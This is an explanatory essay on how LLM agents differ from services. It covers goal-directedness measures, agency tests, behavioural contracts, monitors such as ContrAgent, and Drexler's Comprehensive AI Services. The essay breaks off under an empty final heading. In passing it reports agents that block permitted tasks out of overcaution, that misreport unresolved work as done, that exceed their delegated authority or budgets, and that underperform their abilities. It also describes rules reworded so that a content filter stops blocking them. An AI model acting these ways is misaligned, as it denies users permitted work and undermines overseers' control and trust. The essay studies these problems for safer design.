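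Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and they go too far in calling the choice of frame arbitrary. A car's speed is also relative to a frame, but speed limits can still be enforced because everyone measures from the road. The shop's owner likewise has good reason to draw the boundary around the software as installed and to care about money and messages. Frame-dependence does mean that two people who disagree about whether something is an agent may simply be using different frames, and should check that first.

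### Comparing two explanations

Dennett's account suggests explaining the same behaviour in both ways to see which explanation does better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, did this for a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" explanation is a table that gives the next move for each combination of the last move and whatever is in front of the triangle. An "agent" explanation consists of a goal (one of the balloons) and an error rate, and predicts that the triangle will usually make a best move towards the goal.

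Before seeing any movement, they treat the two types as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent explanations, averaged together, give to the observed moves, and D is the same for the device explanations. A table can fit almost any path, but there are about 280 trillion possible tables, so each one starts with a tiny share of the probability.

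When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation made its moves about 940 times more probable than the device explanation did. The agent explanation also fitted better when the triangle took 66 steps on a route that needed only 36. The device explanation fitted far better when the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall. An observer might well say that the triangle turning at walls "wants to avoid walls", but a simple reaction explains its path better. For random movement, the result was 92% in favour of the device explanation, but both explanations fitted badly. The method compares the two explanations without testing whether either is good.

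The resulting probability also depends on the observer's background knowledge, as Orseau and colleagues accept. A programmer who has read the shop's workflow knows a short rule that explains everything it does, but a customer who sees only sensible replies to her emails may reasonably judge the same workflow to be an agent.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between two explanations with a quantity, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It captures how well the assumption that a system pursues some goal U predicts what the system does:

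MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here d is a decision, s is what the system observes before making it, and n is the number of options. Each m is a model of something that pursues U with a given degree of success and otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. The formula takes the model that best fits the system, compares its predictions with blind guessing, adds up the advantage across all decisions, and averages over the system's actual behaviour (E).

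Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as systematic.

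MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. They also show that the result depends heavily on which outcomes one looks at. At the extreme, every deterministic system is perfectly directed towards producing exactly the output it produces, so they see little point in measuring a language model against its own text. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find conceptual and technical problems in the definition and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. With an instruction as loose as "resolve this complaint", for example, someone has to decide what counts as resolved before measuring anything.

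Another reason MEG can't separate agents from services is that a reliable service can be highly goal-directed without any discretion. If the goal is "customers get back the amount requested, up to what they paid", the refund service would score at least as high for each decision as the shop's agent. The service pursues that goal without fail, while the agent sometimes writes an apology instead.

Measures of this type also confuse a lack of effort with a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's result with what it could have achieved by using all its abilities:

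GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

If random choices would build a 14 cm tower and the model's full ability would build an 18 cm one, a model that builds a 17 cm tower scores 3/4. A model that uses its full ability scores 1, even if it is weak.

Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's full ability by splitting a task into parts and testing each part separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers first tested how accurately the model estimated the height of a single block when that was its only job, then simulated the tower it would build with estimates that accurate. In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disturbances and distracting text. They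 tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times at each block count (three, four and five).

Most of the models performed below their abilities. Every one of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring it up to its full ability. The models came out in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model.

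These models are well behind those of late 2026, so their scores can't be used to judge current agents. Separating effort from skill is still useful, but it has a weakness that Everitt and colleagues point out. They measured only how fully a model pursued the goal in its prompt. If training had also taught a model to be brief, it may have skipped measurements to serve that goal instead.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on 300 grids, ten times each. It chose the best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model responds to the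 task and not to accidental features of the layout.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key 17% of the time, and three quarters of its wrong moves led towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who saw only its behaviour might have concluded that the model wanted keys.

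The researchers then trained a small network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where the model placed itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many failures may therefore come from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid rather than from weak pursuit of the goal. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, since there are only four possible moves and more than one can be best. Simple changes to the internal activity also did not reliably change the model's moves, so it is not yet clear that these internal maps drive its behaviour.

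### Would the system adapt?

All of these measures start from what a system does in the world as it is, which can mislead. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, as if stopping the flow were its goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because a wider pipe would make no difference to what it does. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit does, since it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

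Their example is a mouse on ice. The mouse slides in its chosen direction three times out of four and in the opposite direction otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse can learn this, it should start heading left. It should do the same if the ice begins to carry it opposite to the direction it chose most of the time.

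A further experiment separates goals from means by making the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops reacting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies the agents in a system under several assumptions, including that agents always choose the best action available, which no LLM agent does.

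### Changing what a refund does

The same test can be tried on the shop's three systems as a thought experiment, since Kenton and colleagues do not discuss software of this type. The change should be made in the card network, which the refund service itself relies on, so that it affects all three systems.

| Change | Refund service | Workflow | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network rejects every refund | Returns an error | Follows its error branch, or halts if it has none | Reads the error, then may retry, write to the customer or alert staff |
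| The network issues store credit but still confirms a refund | Carries on as before | Carries on as before | Carries on as before |
| The network issues store credit, and the refund tool's description says so | Carries on as before | Carries on as before | May ask the customer whether credit is acceptable, or pass the case to staff |

The failing refund is a weaker test than it seems, because a workflow with an error branch also does something new when refunds fail. Its programmer foresaw the error, so it is following its old policy in a new situation. The silent switch to store credit shows nothing, because Kenton and colleagues require that the system can find out about the change, and an agent that has only seen confirmations has no reason to act differently.

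The announced change is the informative one. The workflow's code never reads the tool's description, so it will keep issuing store credit to customers who wanted refunds until a programmer changes it. The agent's model receives the description with every request and can take it into account immediately. A developer could also check whether the agent responds for the right reason by telling it that the customer's bank has already returned the £40. If the agent still asks about store credit, it is probably reacting to the wording of the description rather than its consequences.

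Even here, whether something is an agent depends on what one counts as the system. Kenton and colleagues consider a heater that starts to cool the room instead of warming it. The thermostat on the wall won't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. By the same reasoning, the workflow and its programmer together form an agent, and so do the refund service and its owner.

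Training raises the same problem for the LLM agent. Kenton and colleagues hold that a program trained by reinforcement (trial and error with rewards) is generally not an agent once training has ended, because its policy no longer changes. They treat the training process as the agent instead. A language model's learned numbers don't change while it handles a complaint either. The new tool description leaves its policy unchanged if the policy is the complete mapping from text to reply, since the description is just more text, but changes it if the policy is the way the model handles complaints with a given set of tools. The second reading fits the shop's question of whether somebody has to rewrite the software, but the test doesn't require that reading.

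A programmer could also give the workflow a setting for store credit and a branch that asks the customer about it. The workflow would then pass the test for this change but fail it for the next unforeseen one, such as refunds that take a month to arrive. The agent might handle both. The result for each change is a yes or no, but the range of changes a system can handle is a matter of degree.

### Thresholds

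Someone who thinks that agents differ from services in kind can accept nearly all of this. Weight is a matter of degree, but engineers still set weight limits for bridges. Similarly, Franklin and Graesser admitted that their category of agents had fuzzy edges but still excluded payroll programs from it.

The shop's developers reach one threshold when they can no longer list everything the software might do. The complaint workflow has two paths, and one person can check both in an afternoon. An agent that makes ten calls, choosing one of three tools each time, can follow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different sequences, without counting variations in the amounts or the wording of the emails. There is no sharp break between two paths and 59,049, but at some point checking every path becomes impractical.

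A separate threshold is passed when software can take an irreversible action without a person approving it first. The nightly invoice job is past this threshold but nowhere near the first one. An agent that needs approval for every email and refund has passed only the first.

This reply keeps the distinction but gives up the idea of a single boundary between services and agents. If the line that matters depends on whether one is testing software or guarding money, there are several boundaries, each of which matters for a stated purpose. Abel and colleagues claim something close to this, except that here the choice of frame is not arbitrary, because it depends on the purpose. The reply also explains why people can argue for so long about a system like Anthropic's orchestrator. Someone drawing a diagram of it would treat it as a workflow, while someone who has to predict which subtasks it will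 hand out would treat it as an agent.

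## The view that an agent can be offered as a service under contract

Researchers in services computing, the field that grew up around web services, accept that agents, unlike plain services, have discretion. They argue that a provider can still offer an agent as a service if the contract covers that discretion. They start from the customer's questions. For example, a shop that buys complaint handling from another firm has little reason to care whether the firm's software counts as an agent, but it wants to know what it can ask for, what it can rely on, and what the software will not do.

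W3C's scheme allows an agent to be offered as a service, so the hard part is writing the contract. A contract for refund(order, amount) is short because the software has nothing to decide, but a contract for "resolve this complaint" has to set limits on choices the agent hasn't made yet.

### Turning an agent into a service

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Services Computing*, define an agentic service as an autonomous agent that a provider exposes and manages as a service, under explicit constraints. Half of the definition describes an agent: the software takes on a goal, interprets it in context, chooses tools and adapts to what it finds. The other half describes a service, with a stable identity, stated capabilities, permissions, expected quality and records of each run. An ordinary agent has only the first half. Deng and colleagues call the work of adding the second "serviceization",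 and they sort what a provider has to describe into three elements:

- **Intent:** the goals that callers may delegate, and what the service claims it can do with them. The shop's agent might accept complaints about damaged or late goods but not legal claims.
- **State:** the context and memory that the service carries within a run and between runs, with rules on who can see them, how long they last and how to restore them after a failure.
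- **Control:** the tools the service may use, the rules on its behaviour, and the means by which outsiders can interrupt it, read its logs and audit it.

An agent's choices depend on its context, so details left over from one customer's complaint could affect the next customer's refund. The contract therefore has to cover any state the agent keeps between customers.

The control element departs from the long-standing practice in service design of hiding everything behind the interface. A caller of the refund service doesn't need its logs, because a failed refund shows up as an error. But an agent can break several rules and then report that a complaint is resolved, and only a record of its actions would reveal the violations.

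An agent's interface can be ordinary. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* suggests that a remote agent could expose some of its skills through MCP, if they are well defined and callers can use them like stateless tools. The courier's claims agent might then appear as assess_claim(order, photo), which returns an amount. The shop's agent would call it just as it calls the refund service, although the claims agent might make thirty model calls and have to judge who broke the lamp. The input schema covers only the format of the request, so the rest of the contract has to cover everything else the caller relies on.

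### What agents could inherit from services

In the manifesto *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, Beheshti, Chang and eight other services researchers (2026) complain that developers of agents are repeating the mistakes of early distributed computing. For example, agents usually advertise what they can do in informal, unverified descriptions that bind no one. As a remedy, the researchers propose the formula "Agentic Service = Agent + Service Contract + Harness + Governance Metadata". The metadata are meant to make the agent's actions traceable and revocable.

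The central document is the delegation contract, which sets out the scope of a delegated goal, the authority granted with it, how long that authority lasts, how to revoke it and who is accountable. The harness enforces this contract and can cut the agent off. In one of the manifesto's examples, a company asks a procurement agent to compare quotes and prepare purchase orders. The agent's credentials might also let it place the orders, so it could exceed what the company had delegated while staying within its technical permissions.

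Beheshti and colleagues list seven concepts that agents could take over from services, each of which has to change on the way:

| Concept | For the refund service | For an agentic service |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Message formats and the effect of a refund | Also the goals it accepts, how uncertain its results are, and the terms of delegation |
| Discovery | Callers search by interface | Callers search by goal |
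| Composition | A programmer connects services in advance | An agent connects them at run time, within set limits |
| Quality of service | Speed, cost and availability | Also accuracy, faithfulness to the goal and compliance |
| Lifecycle | Build, test, deploy, update | Also watch for changes in behaviour, including after a model update |
| Governance | Policies for running and changing services | A harness enforces tool permissions, approvals and revocation |
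| Monitoring | Logs of requests and replies | Records that link each action to the goal, data and decisions behind it |

The manifesto also sets minimum controls for each of five levels of autonomy. An agent that only gives advice needs to explain itself and cite its sources, while one that acts alone where the stakes are high needs certification, audits and a liability model.

All of this is a research programme without experiments, and some of its hardest questions are still open, such as how to write down a goal and how to formalise delegation. Other researchers have worked on these questions directly, mostly by adapting an older method for checking ordinary programs.

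### From fixed conditions to probabilities

The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer set out that method, design by contract, in 1992. A programmer attaches conditions to a piece of code. Preconditions must hold before a call, postconditions must hold after it, and invariants must hold before and after every call. For refund(order, amount), they might be:

- **Precondition:** the order exists, and 0 < amount ≤ balance left to refund
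- **Postcondition:** new balance = old balance − amount
- **Invariant:** 0 ≤ total refunded ≤ total paid

The conditions also determine who is at fault. If the precondition fails, the caller made a bad request. If the precondition holds but the postcondition fails, the service did its job badly.

Song (2026) points out in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* that design by contract assumes a program always gives the same output for the same input. An agent may handle the same complaint well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. "The complaint is resolved" is also hard to write as a condition like the ones above.

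*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) handles the variation by sorting rules by how serious a breach would be. A contract has preconditions, invariants on the agent's state, and governance policies on its actions, such as spending limits and banned tools. Each invariant or policy is either hard or soft. A single breach of a hard rule breaks the contract. The agent may breach a soft rule, such as keeping a professional tone, if it complies again within a recovery window of k steps. The contract also lists ways to recover from soft breaches, such as asking the model to try again.

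Formally, an agent satisfies the contract with parameters (p, δ, k) if two things are true:

- P(every hard rule holds at every step) ≥ p
- P(whenever the share of soft rules kept drops below 1 − δ, it recovers within k steps) ≥ p

For example, if p = 0.95, δ = 0.2 and k = 2, the agent must avoid hard breaches in at least 95% of sessions. In at least 95% of sessions, it must also never leave more than a fifth of the soft rules broken for more than two steps.

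Recovery makes a large difference in long sessions. Suppose an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps. The chance that it complies for 100 steps in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If recovery repairs 95% of breaches, the chance that every breach is repaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. But recovery helps only where repair is possible. The harness can have the model rewrite a rude draft, but it can't get back money sent to the wrong customer. An agent that keeps the hard rules with probability 0.99 per step still has only a 37% chance of keeping them for 100 steps.

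Bhardwaj also models drift, the gradual departure of an agent from its contract. If behaviour drifts at a steady rate α, and corrections pull it back at γ times the current drift, the drift settles at an average of α/γ. In this model, doubling γ halves the average drift.

To test the contracts, Bhardwaj ran 420 sessions in which seven models acted as a financial adviser. In half the sessions, the model was given the contract's rules, a monitor checked each reply, and the model had one chance per turn to correct a soft breach. In the other half, the model was given only the background to the task. Average hard compliance was 97.3% with contracts and 96.1% without. The monitor logged hard breaches but did not try to repair them, so this small gain presumably came from giving the models the rules.

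Soft compliance was much lower with contracts (82.9%) than without them (98.2%). Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect", in which contracts reveal breaches that would otherwise go unseen. This explanation is unconvincing, because Bhardwaj says the same evaluator scored both sets of sessions against the same rules. It found about six soft breaches per session with contracts and about one breach per ten sessions without them. Each session had six turns, so the rate with contracts was about one breach per turn, which would fit a single rule failing every time. Either the contracts made the agents worse at following soft rules or the scoring treated the two sets differently, so the figures don't show that contracts improve soft behaviour.

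In the experiment, contract terms such as "prohibited" and "session termination" set off the content filter on Microsoft's Azure platform, which blocked 40–60% of legitimate sessions. Bhardwaj had to reword the rules and use a less strict filter.

### Stopping a bad call before it runs

Hard rules need a check that acts before a violation does damage. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents one called ContrAgent, which compares each proposed tool call with a contract about the whole sequence of calls. It uses assume-guarantee contracts, which engineers developed for software-controlled physical systems. The assumption is what the agent's surroundings must supply, and the guarantee is what the agent must do in return. The agent breaks the contract only if the assumption holds and the guarantee does not.

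One of their examples is a refund policy. The assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee that the agent refunds only within the authorised limit. If the agent pays too much because the policy service sent bad data, the policy service is at fault. This extends Meyer's division of blame from a single call to a whole run.

The guarantees are written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. One of them amounts to this:

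(no refund until approval) and always (refund amount ≤ $42)

Software turns the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that reads one action at a time. If the agent has approval and proposes a $50 refund, no later action could make the formula true again, so ContrAgent rejects the call. It sends the model the reason and, where it can, the next step.

A contract can also create obligations. If every refund requires a confirmation, the contract stays pending after each refund until the agent sends the confirmation, and fails if the session ends first. The shop could also require that a refund follow every promise of one, to catch an agent that promises a refund and then stops.

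Xiao and colleagues tried ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents follow explicit operating procedures in seven customer-service settings, such as a bank and a library. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 tasks per setting, they got these averages:

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
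| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompt and the second model prevented most forbidden actions, but they also stopped many permitted ones. The gap between them and ContrAgent widened as procedures grew. On tasks with ten or more rules, an agent with the procedure in its prompt completed only 18% of what it was allowed to do, while under ContrAgent the figure never fell below 77%. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden actions, but ContrAgent still blocked 98% because its checks don't depend on the model.

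These results are strong, but the rules suited the method. SOPBench's procedures already consist of explicit conditions, and Xiao and colleagues compiled their contracts from those same procedures. A shop policy that tells staff to use common sense with loyal customers would contain few conditions to compile.

Rules about procedure matter even when the outcome is right. Xiao and colleagues examined recorded customer-service runs from another benchmark and found that Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, reliably reached the correct result on many tasks but did not reliably do so on any of them without breaking a procedural rule.

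### Acceptable outcomes and missing evidence

A complaint may have several good outcomes, which a single postcondition can't capture. Song's answer is a contract with five parts, b = (C, I, A, V, G):

- **C, context:** the caller's authority, the state of the session and the evidence the agent needs
- **I, inputs:** the requests that the contract covers
- **A, acceptable outcomes:** a class of results, any of which satisfies the contract
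- **V, verdict:** a procedure that grades a run as a pass, a fail or indeterminate
- **G, operating envelope:** limits on time, cost and tool calls, and absolute prohibitions

A run must pass both checks by code and grading by a language model. If a grader can't reach a conclusion about a safety rule, the run fails.

Song pays particular attention to missing evidence, distinguishing a lookup that finds no order from one that fails. If the order database times out and the agent tells the customer "you have no such order", the agent makes a false statement because of a technical fault. The contract therefore specifies when the agent must abstain (draw no conclusion and say why), escalate (pass the decision to a person) or clarify (ask the customer what she means).

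The contract contains numbered rules but no prompts or tool names, so a provider can change the model, or replace the agent with a fixed workflow, and test the new version against the same rules. This keeps W3C's separation of a service from the program that carries it out. Song illustrates the method with two cases but reports no controlled experiment, so there is no evidence yet that teams using it build better agents.

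### Budgets

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. The paper's contracts cover inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resources, time, success criteria and conditions for stopping. Consumption of each resource, such as web searches or model tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for), must stay within a budget. An agent that delegates work must divide its own budget among its helpers, so their budgets can't add up to more than it has.

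In 50 runs of a three-agent research pipeline, no allocation broke this rule, but one agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. Overruns like this can happen because the monitor can count the tokens a model call uses only after the call ends, so the contract can block the next call but can't interrupt one that is exceeding the budget.

Ye and Tan also had one model write programs and another review them, on 70 coding problems. The models used an average of 3,461 tokens when limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, compared with 34,606 when they had six rounds and no token limit. Without a token limit, use varied so widely that a few very long runs probably account for much of the 90% reduction. The limited agents solved 37 problems and the others solved 42. That difference is not statistically significant, but an experiment with 70 problems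 could easily miss a real loss of this size.

### Service levels

A service-level agreement sets measurable targets over many calls, such as 99.9% availability. Deng and colleagues cite AgentSLA, a scheme that extends such agreements with quality measures for agents, and the manifesto proposes adding accuracy, faithfulness to the goal and compliance. A provider can calculate availability from a log, but somebody has to judge whether an agent was faithful to its goal. The provider also has to measure reliability over repeated runs before it can promise any target.

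Song sets one target for the rate of prohibited actions and another for the rate of avoidable abstentions, where the agent refuses a case or passes it on although it had the evidence and authority to decide. Lowering one rate tends to raise the other, so with only the first target, an agent could do well by sending every complaint to staff. Song allows no prohibited actions, so the second model in the SOPBench test, which blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, would have narrowly missed the first target. It would have missed the second by a wide margin because it also blocked most of the allowed tasks.

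### A contract for the refund agent

These pieces can be put together for the shop's agent. The figures in this contract are invented:

| Part | Terms | Who or what checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | The customer has logged in as the buyer. The order service returns correct records. | Code checks the login; the shop answers for its records |
| Hard rules | Read the order before refunding. Never refund more than the price of the items reported broken. Get staff approval above £100. Never email that a refund has been made unless the refund service has confirmed it. | Code, before each call |
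| Soft rules | Apologise. Answer every question the customer asked. | A second model reads each draft email and may return it once, then staff take over |
| Acceptable outcomes | A confirmed refund and an email stating the amount; a request for a photograph; a refusal with reasons; a handover to staff | Code checks that the run ended in one of these; staff review a sample |
| Missing evidence | If the order lookup fails, promise nothing and hand over to staff. | Code |
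| Limits | 15 tool calls, ten minutes and 50p of model use per run | Code, between calls |
| Service level | No hard breaches. Unnecessary handovers in at most 10% of cases. A first reply within an hour in 95% of cases. | Logs and the sample review |

Under this contract, the agent in the lamp case can look up order 1182, refund £40 and email the customer. If the agent requests the same refund again by mistake, the harness blocks the call, because the total would exceed the price of the broken lamp. The refund service's own contract would have allowed the second refund. The harness also blocks an email announcing a refund the agent never made.

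One of the hard rules can depend on a model's interpretation. To calculate the price of "the items reported broken", the code needs a list of those items. A form with tick boxes would supply it, but if the customer writes a letter, a model has to interpret the letter, and the limit is then only as reliable as that interpretation.

The contract also protects the shop better than the customer. Code can stop the agent from paying too much, but if the agent wrongly refuses a refund and gives a polite reason, the run still ends in one of the acceptable outcomes, and only the sample review might catch the mistake.

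### Five agents in a row

Suppose the shop splits the job among five agents, which read the complaint, check the order, decide the amount, make the refund and write to the customer. Each keeps its contract on 95% of complaints, and a complaint goes well only if all five do. If their failures are independent, the probability that a complaint goes well is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Bhardwaj's first paper uses this calculation and adds the handoffs between agents. If each of the four handoffs works 98% of the time, the probability drops to about 0.71.

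Without the assumption of independence, and leaving the handoffs aside, the answer could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95. Take 100 complaints, on five of which each agent fails. If all the agents fail on the same five, the other 95 complaints go well. If no two agents ever fail on the same complaint, 25 complaints go wrong and only 75 go well. For m agents with success probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the general limits are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

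max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

For the shop, the lower limit is 5 × 0.95 − 4 = 0.75, only about two percentage points below the rate if the agents are independent. With less reliable agents, dropping the independence assumption can leave no guarantee at all. Four agents that each succeed 75% of the time have a joint success rate of 0.32 if they are independent, but the guaranteed rate without that assumption is zero.

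Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested whether failures are independent. They ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another, varied whether the two shared a model, and scored the results with code alone. When both agents were copies of the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced this association. Choosing one from another vendor made no significant further difference.

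How much this matters depends on how the agents are arranged. In a chain, it helps if the agents fail on the same complaints, because more complaints then get through without any failure. The first paper warned that multiplying probabilities would be too optimistic for agents that share a model, but the second paper shows that for chains it is too pessimistic.

Assuming that agents fail independently is too optimistic when one serves as a backup or check for another. The agents that shared a model kept their contracts on about 61% of missions. If their failures were independent, two of them would both fail on about 15% of missions (0.39²). With a 90% overlap, both would fail on about 37%, only slightly below the 39% failure rate of a single agent. A shop that has a second copy of the same model check its refunds may gain very little from it.

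The second paper also shows how to guarantee a minimum success rate without assuming independence. If the shop can run the whole chain, it should count how often the chain succeeds. If it only has data on parts of the chain, it can measure how often pairs or triples of agents succeed together. A linear program then searches all the joint probabilities consistent with those measurements, with a margin for sampling error, and returns the lowest success rate for the whole chain. On data from a four-stage chain, the guaranteed minimum was 0.25 using pairs alone and 0.41 with triples added.

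Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against fitting a standard statistical model of dependence instead. They prove that if such a model overstates the chain's reliability, more data makes the error worse, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number. Their own guarantee holds only for the AI models, tasks and arrangement measured. A provider has to measure again whenever it updates its model, which makes a joint success rate an awkward term in a long-running contract.

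### What a contract leaves open

Suppose the two lamps were a matching pair that the shop no longer sells. A customer with one broken lamp can't replace it, so the fairest settlement might be to take back both and refund £80. The contract forbids this because it caps the refund at the price of the broken item. The owner could add a clause about matching pairs, but only after somebody has thought of them. A clause requiring a "fair" refund would cover the case, but whoever checks it would have to make the same judgement as the agent. The agent could hand the case to staff, which is safe but returns the decision to the people whose work the agent was supposed to reduce.

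A contract can limit actions and outcomes that people can state in advance and observe afterwards. But people often use an agent because they can't fully state the right outcome. Xiao and colleagues found this limit when they used contracts to look for unsafe behaviour in 571 recorded agent conversations. The contracts caught 87% of the unsafe conversations with few false alarms, but the rest were unsafe because of what was said, which can't be judged by checking tool calls.

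Defenders of the view can reply that contracts for human services have the same gap. A family that hires a decorator agrees on the rooms, the colours and the price, and leaves much of the rest to the decorator's judgement. A contract with a lawyer can't specify every outcome either. Economists call such agreements incomplete contracts, and Ye and Tan draw on the idea to separate what counts as success from how the agent achieves it.

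The reply shows that an incomplete contract can still be worth having, but it doesn't show that the gap is equally harmless for agents. A decorator wants to be hired again, and the family can sue over bad work. Ye and Tan point out that an LLM agent usually exists for one task and then disappears, so penalties can't discipline it. Penalties can still discipline the firm that provides the agent, much as they do when a firm's employees do the work. Agents that share a model are also less varied than employees, so they are more likely to all make the same mistake. Ten employees might interpret "fair" in several ways, and one of them may notice that a colleague has got it wrong.

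Song's method has a procedure for filling the gap over time. When a request exposes an unclear or missing rule, the team records a "contract defect", and the contract's owner decides how to amend the contract. For complaints, this could eventually undermine the case for an agent, because once the contract specifies the right outcome for nearly every complaint, a programmer could turn most of it into a workflow.

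That doesn't happen where people can recognise a good result without knowing how to reach it. In Anthropic's test-repair example, the contract could require that all the tests pass and that the agent doesn't change the tests. Code can check both conditions, and the agent still has to find the fault. Contracts suit agents best in this kind of work. In complaint handling, a contract can rule out many known mistakes, but the shop still has to judge whether the settlements are good.

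## The view that services should be built instead of agents

Some people recommend building services or workflows wherever possible, rather than putting agents under contract. Engineers recommend this because services are cheaper and easier to predict, while some AI safety researchers worry about what very capable agents might do with their discretion.

### Comprehensive AI Services

The best-known safety argument is by Eric Drexler, an engineer previously known for his work on nanotechnology. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) responds to a common picture of advanced AI, in which a single agent improves itself until it far surpasses people in every field and then pursues some goal of its own. Drexler proposed that a large collection of services could provide the same abilities, and called this model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

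Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system carries out for a client. His main example is translation, where the task ends once the system has taken in a text and returned a translation. Translating well may require deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but the system applies that knowledge only to the text it is given, and nothing in the task rewards it for influencing what happens afterward. Drexler calls such tasks bounded, because they have a limited scope and use limited time and resources, and episodic, because each one starts afresh.

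In CAIS, general ability comes from the service of developing new services, since a single service such as a translation system can't also design a bridge. When a client wants something that no existing service does, some services interpret the request and suggest designs, and others build the new system, test it and monitor it in use. Drexler expects this process to speed up as AI gradually automates human tasks, including the ones that make up AI research. No system has to modify itself, because the improvement takes place in the research process and the systems it produces can stay fixed.

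CAIS allows for agents, such as self-driving cars, as one kind of product among many. Drexler advises against building an agent that contains the whole research process, keeps changing itself and pursues open-ended goals. He thinks there is little practical reason to build one if services can already do everything people would want from it. He also thinks services are easier to control, because developers can test each component separately, have independent systems criticise one another's proposals, and limit what each system knows and remembers. Optimising a system for a bounded task should narrow its behaviour further, because work on anything else is wasted.

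By this standard, the shop's complaint agent is closer to a service than to the agents Drexler worries about. It chooses its own steps, but its job is small and it stops after at most 15 tool calls or ten minutes per complaint. Drexler mainly distinguishes bounded tasks from open-ended goals, and he admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. His argument therefore gives the shop little reason to replace its agent with a workflow, though it is a reason not to give the agent an open-ended goal such as "keep customers happy" and leave it running for years with the power to buy servers and retrain itself.

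Drexler doesn't claim that services are safe in general. They could help someone build a dangerous agent, make criminals more capable, or please the people they harm, as addictive games do. Interacting services could also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

### What language models changed

Drexler revisited his model after OpenAI released GPT-4 and thought most of it had held up, since companies were selling translation, summaries and programming help as services and adapting general models to particular tasks. But he had expected many specialised systems, whereas a single language model could do all of these jobs. He had argued that packing general ability into one system adds needless complexity, and he now thought language models undercut this argument significantly, though not decisively.

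He also granted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. A language model may have no goals of its own, but it can play the part of an agent that does, including a dangerous one. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than an arrangement of agents with narrower tasks.

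A model that answers one request at a time looks like a good example of a bounded service, and a developer can turn it into an agent by adding a basic agent loop, which takes a modest amount of ordinary code. Services came first, as Drexler predicted, but they made agents easier to build.

### The everyday engineering version

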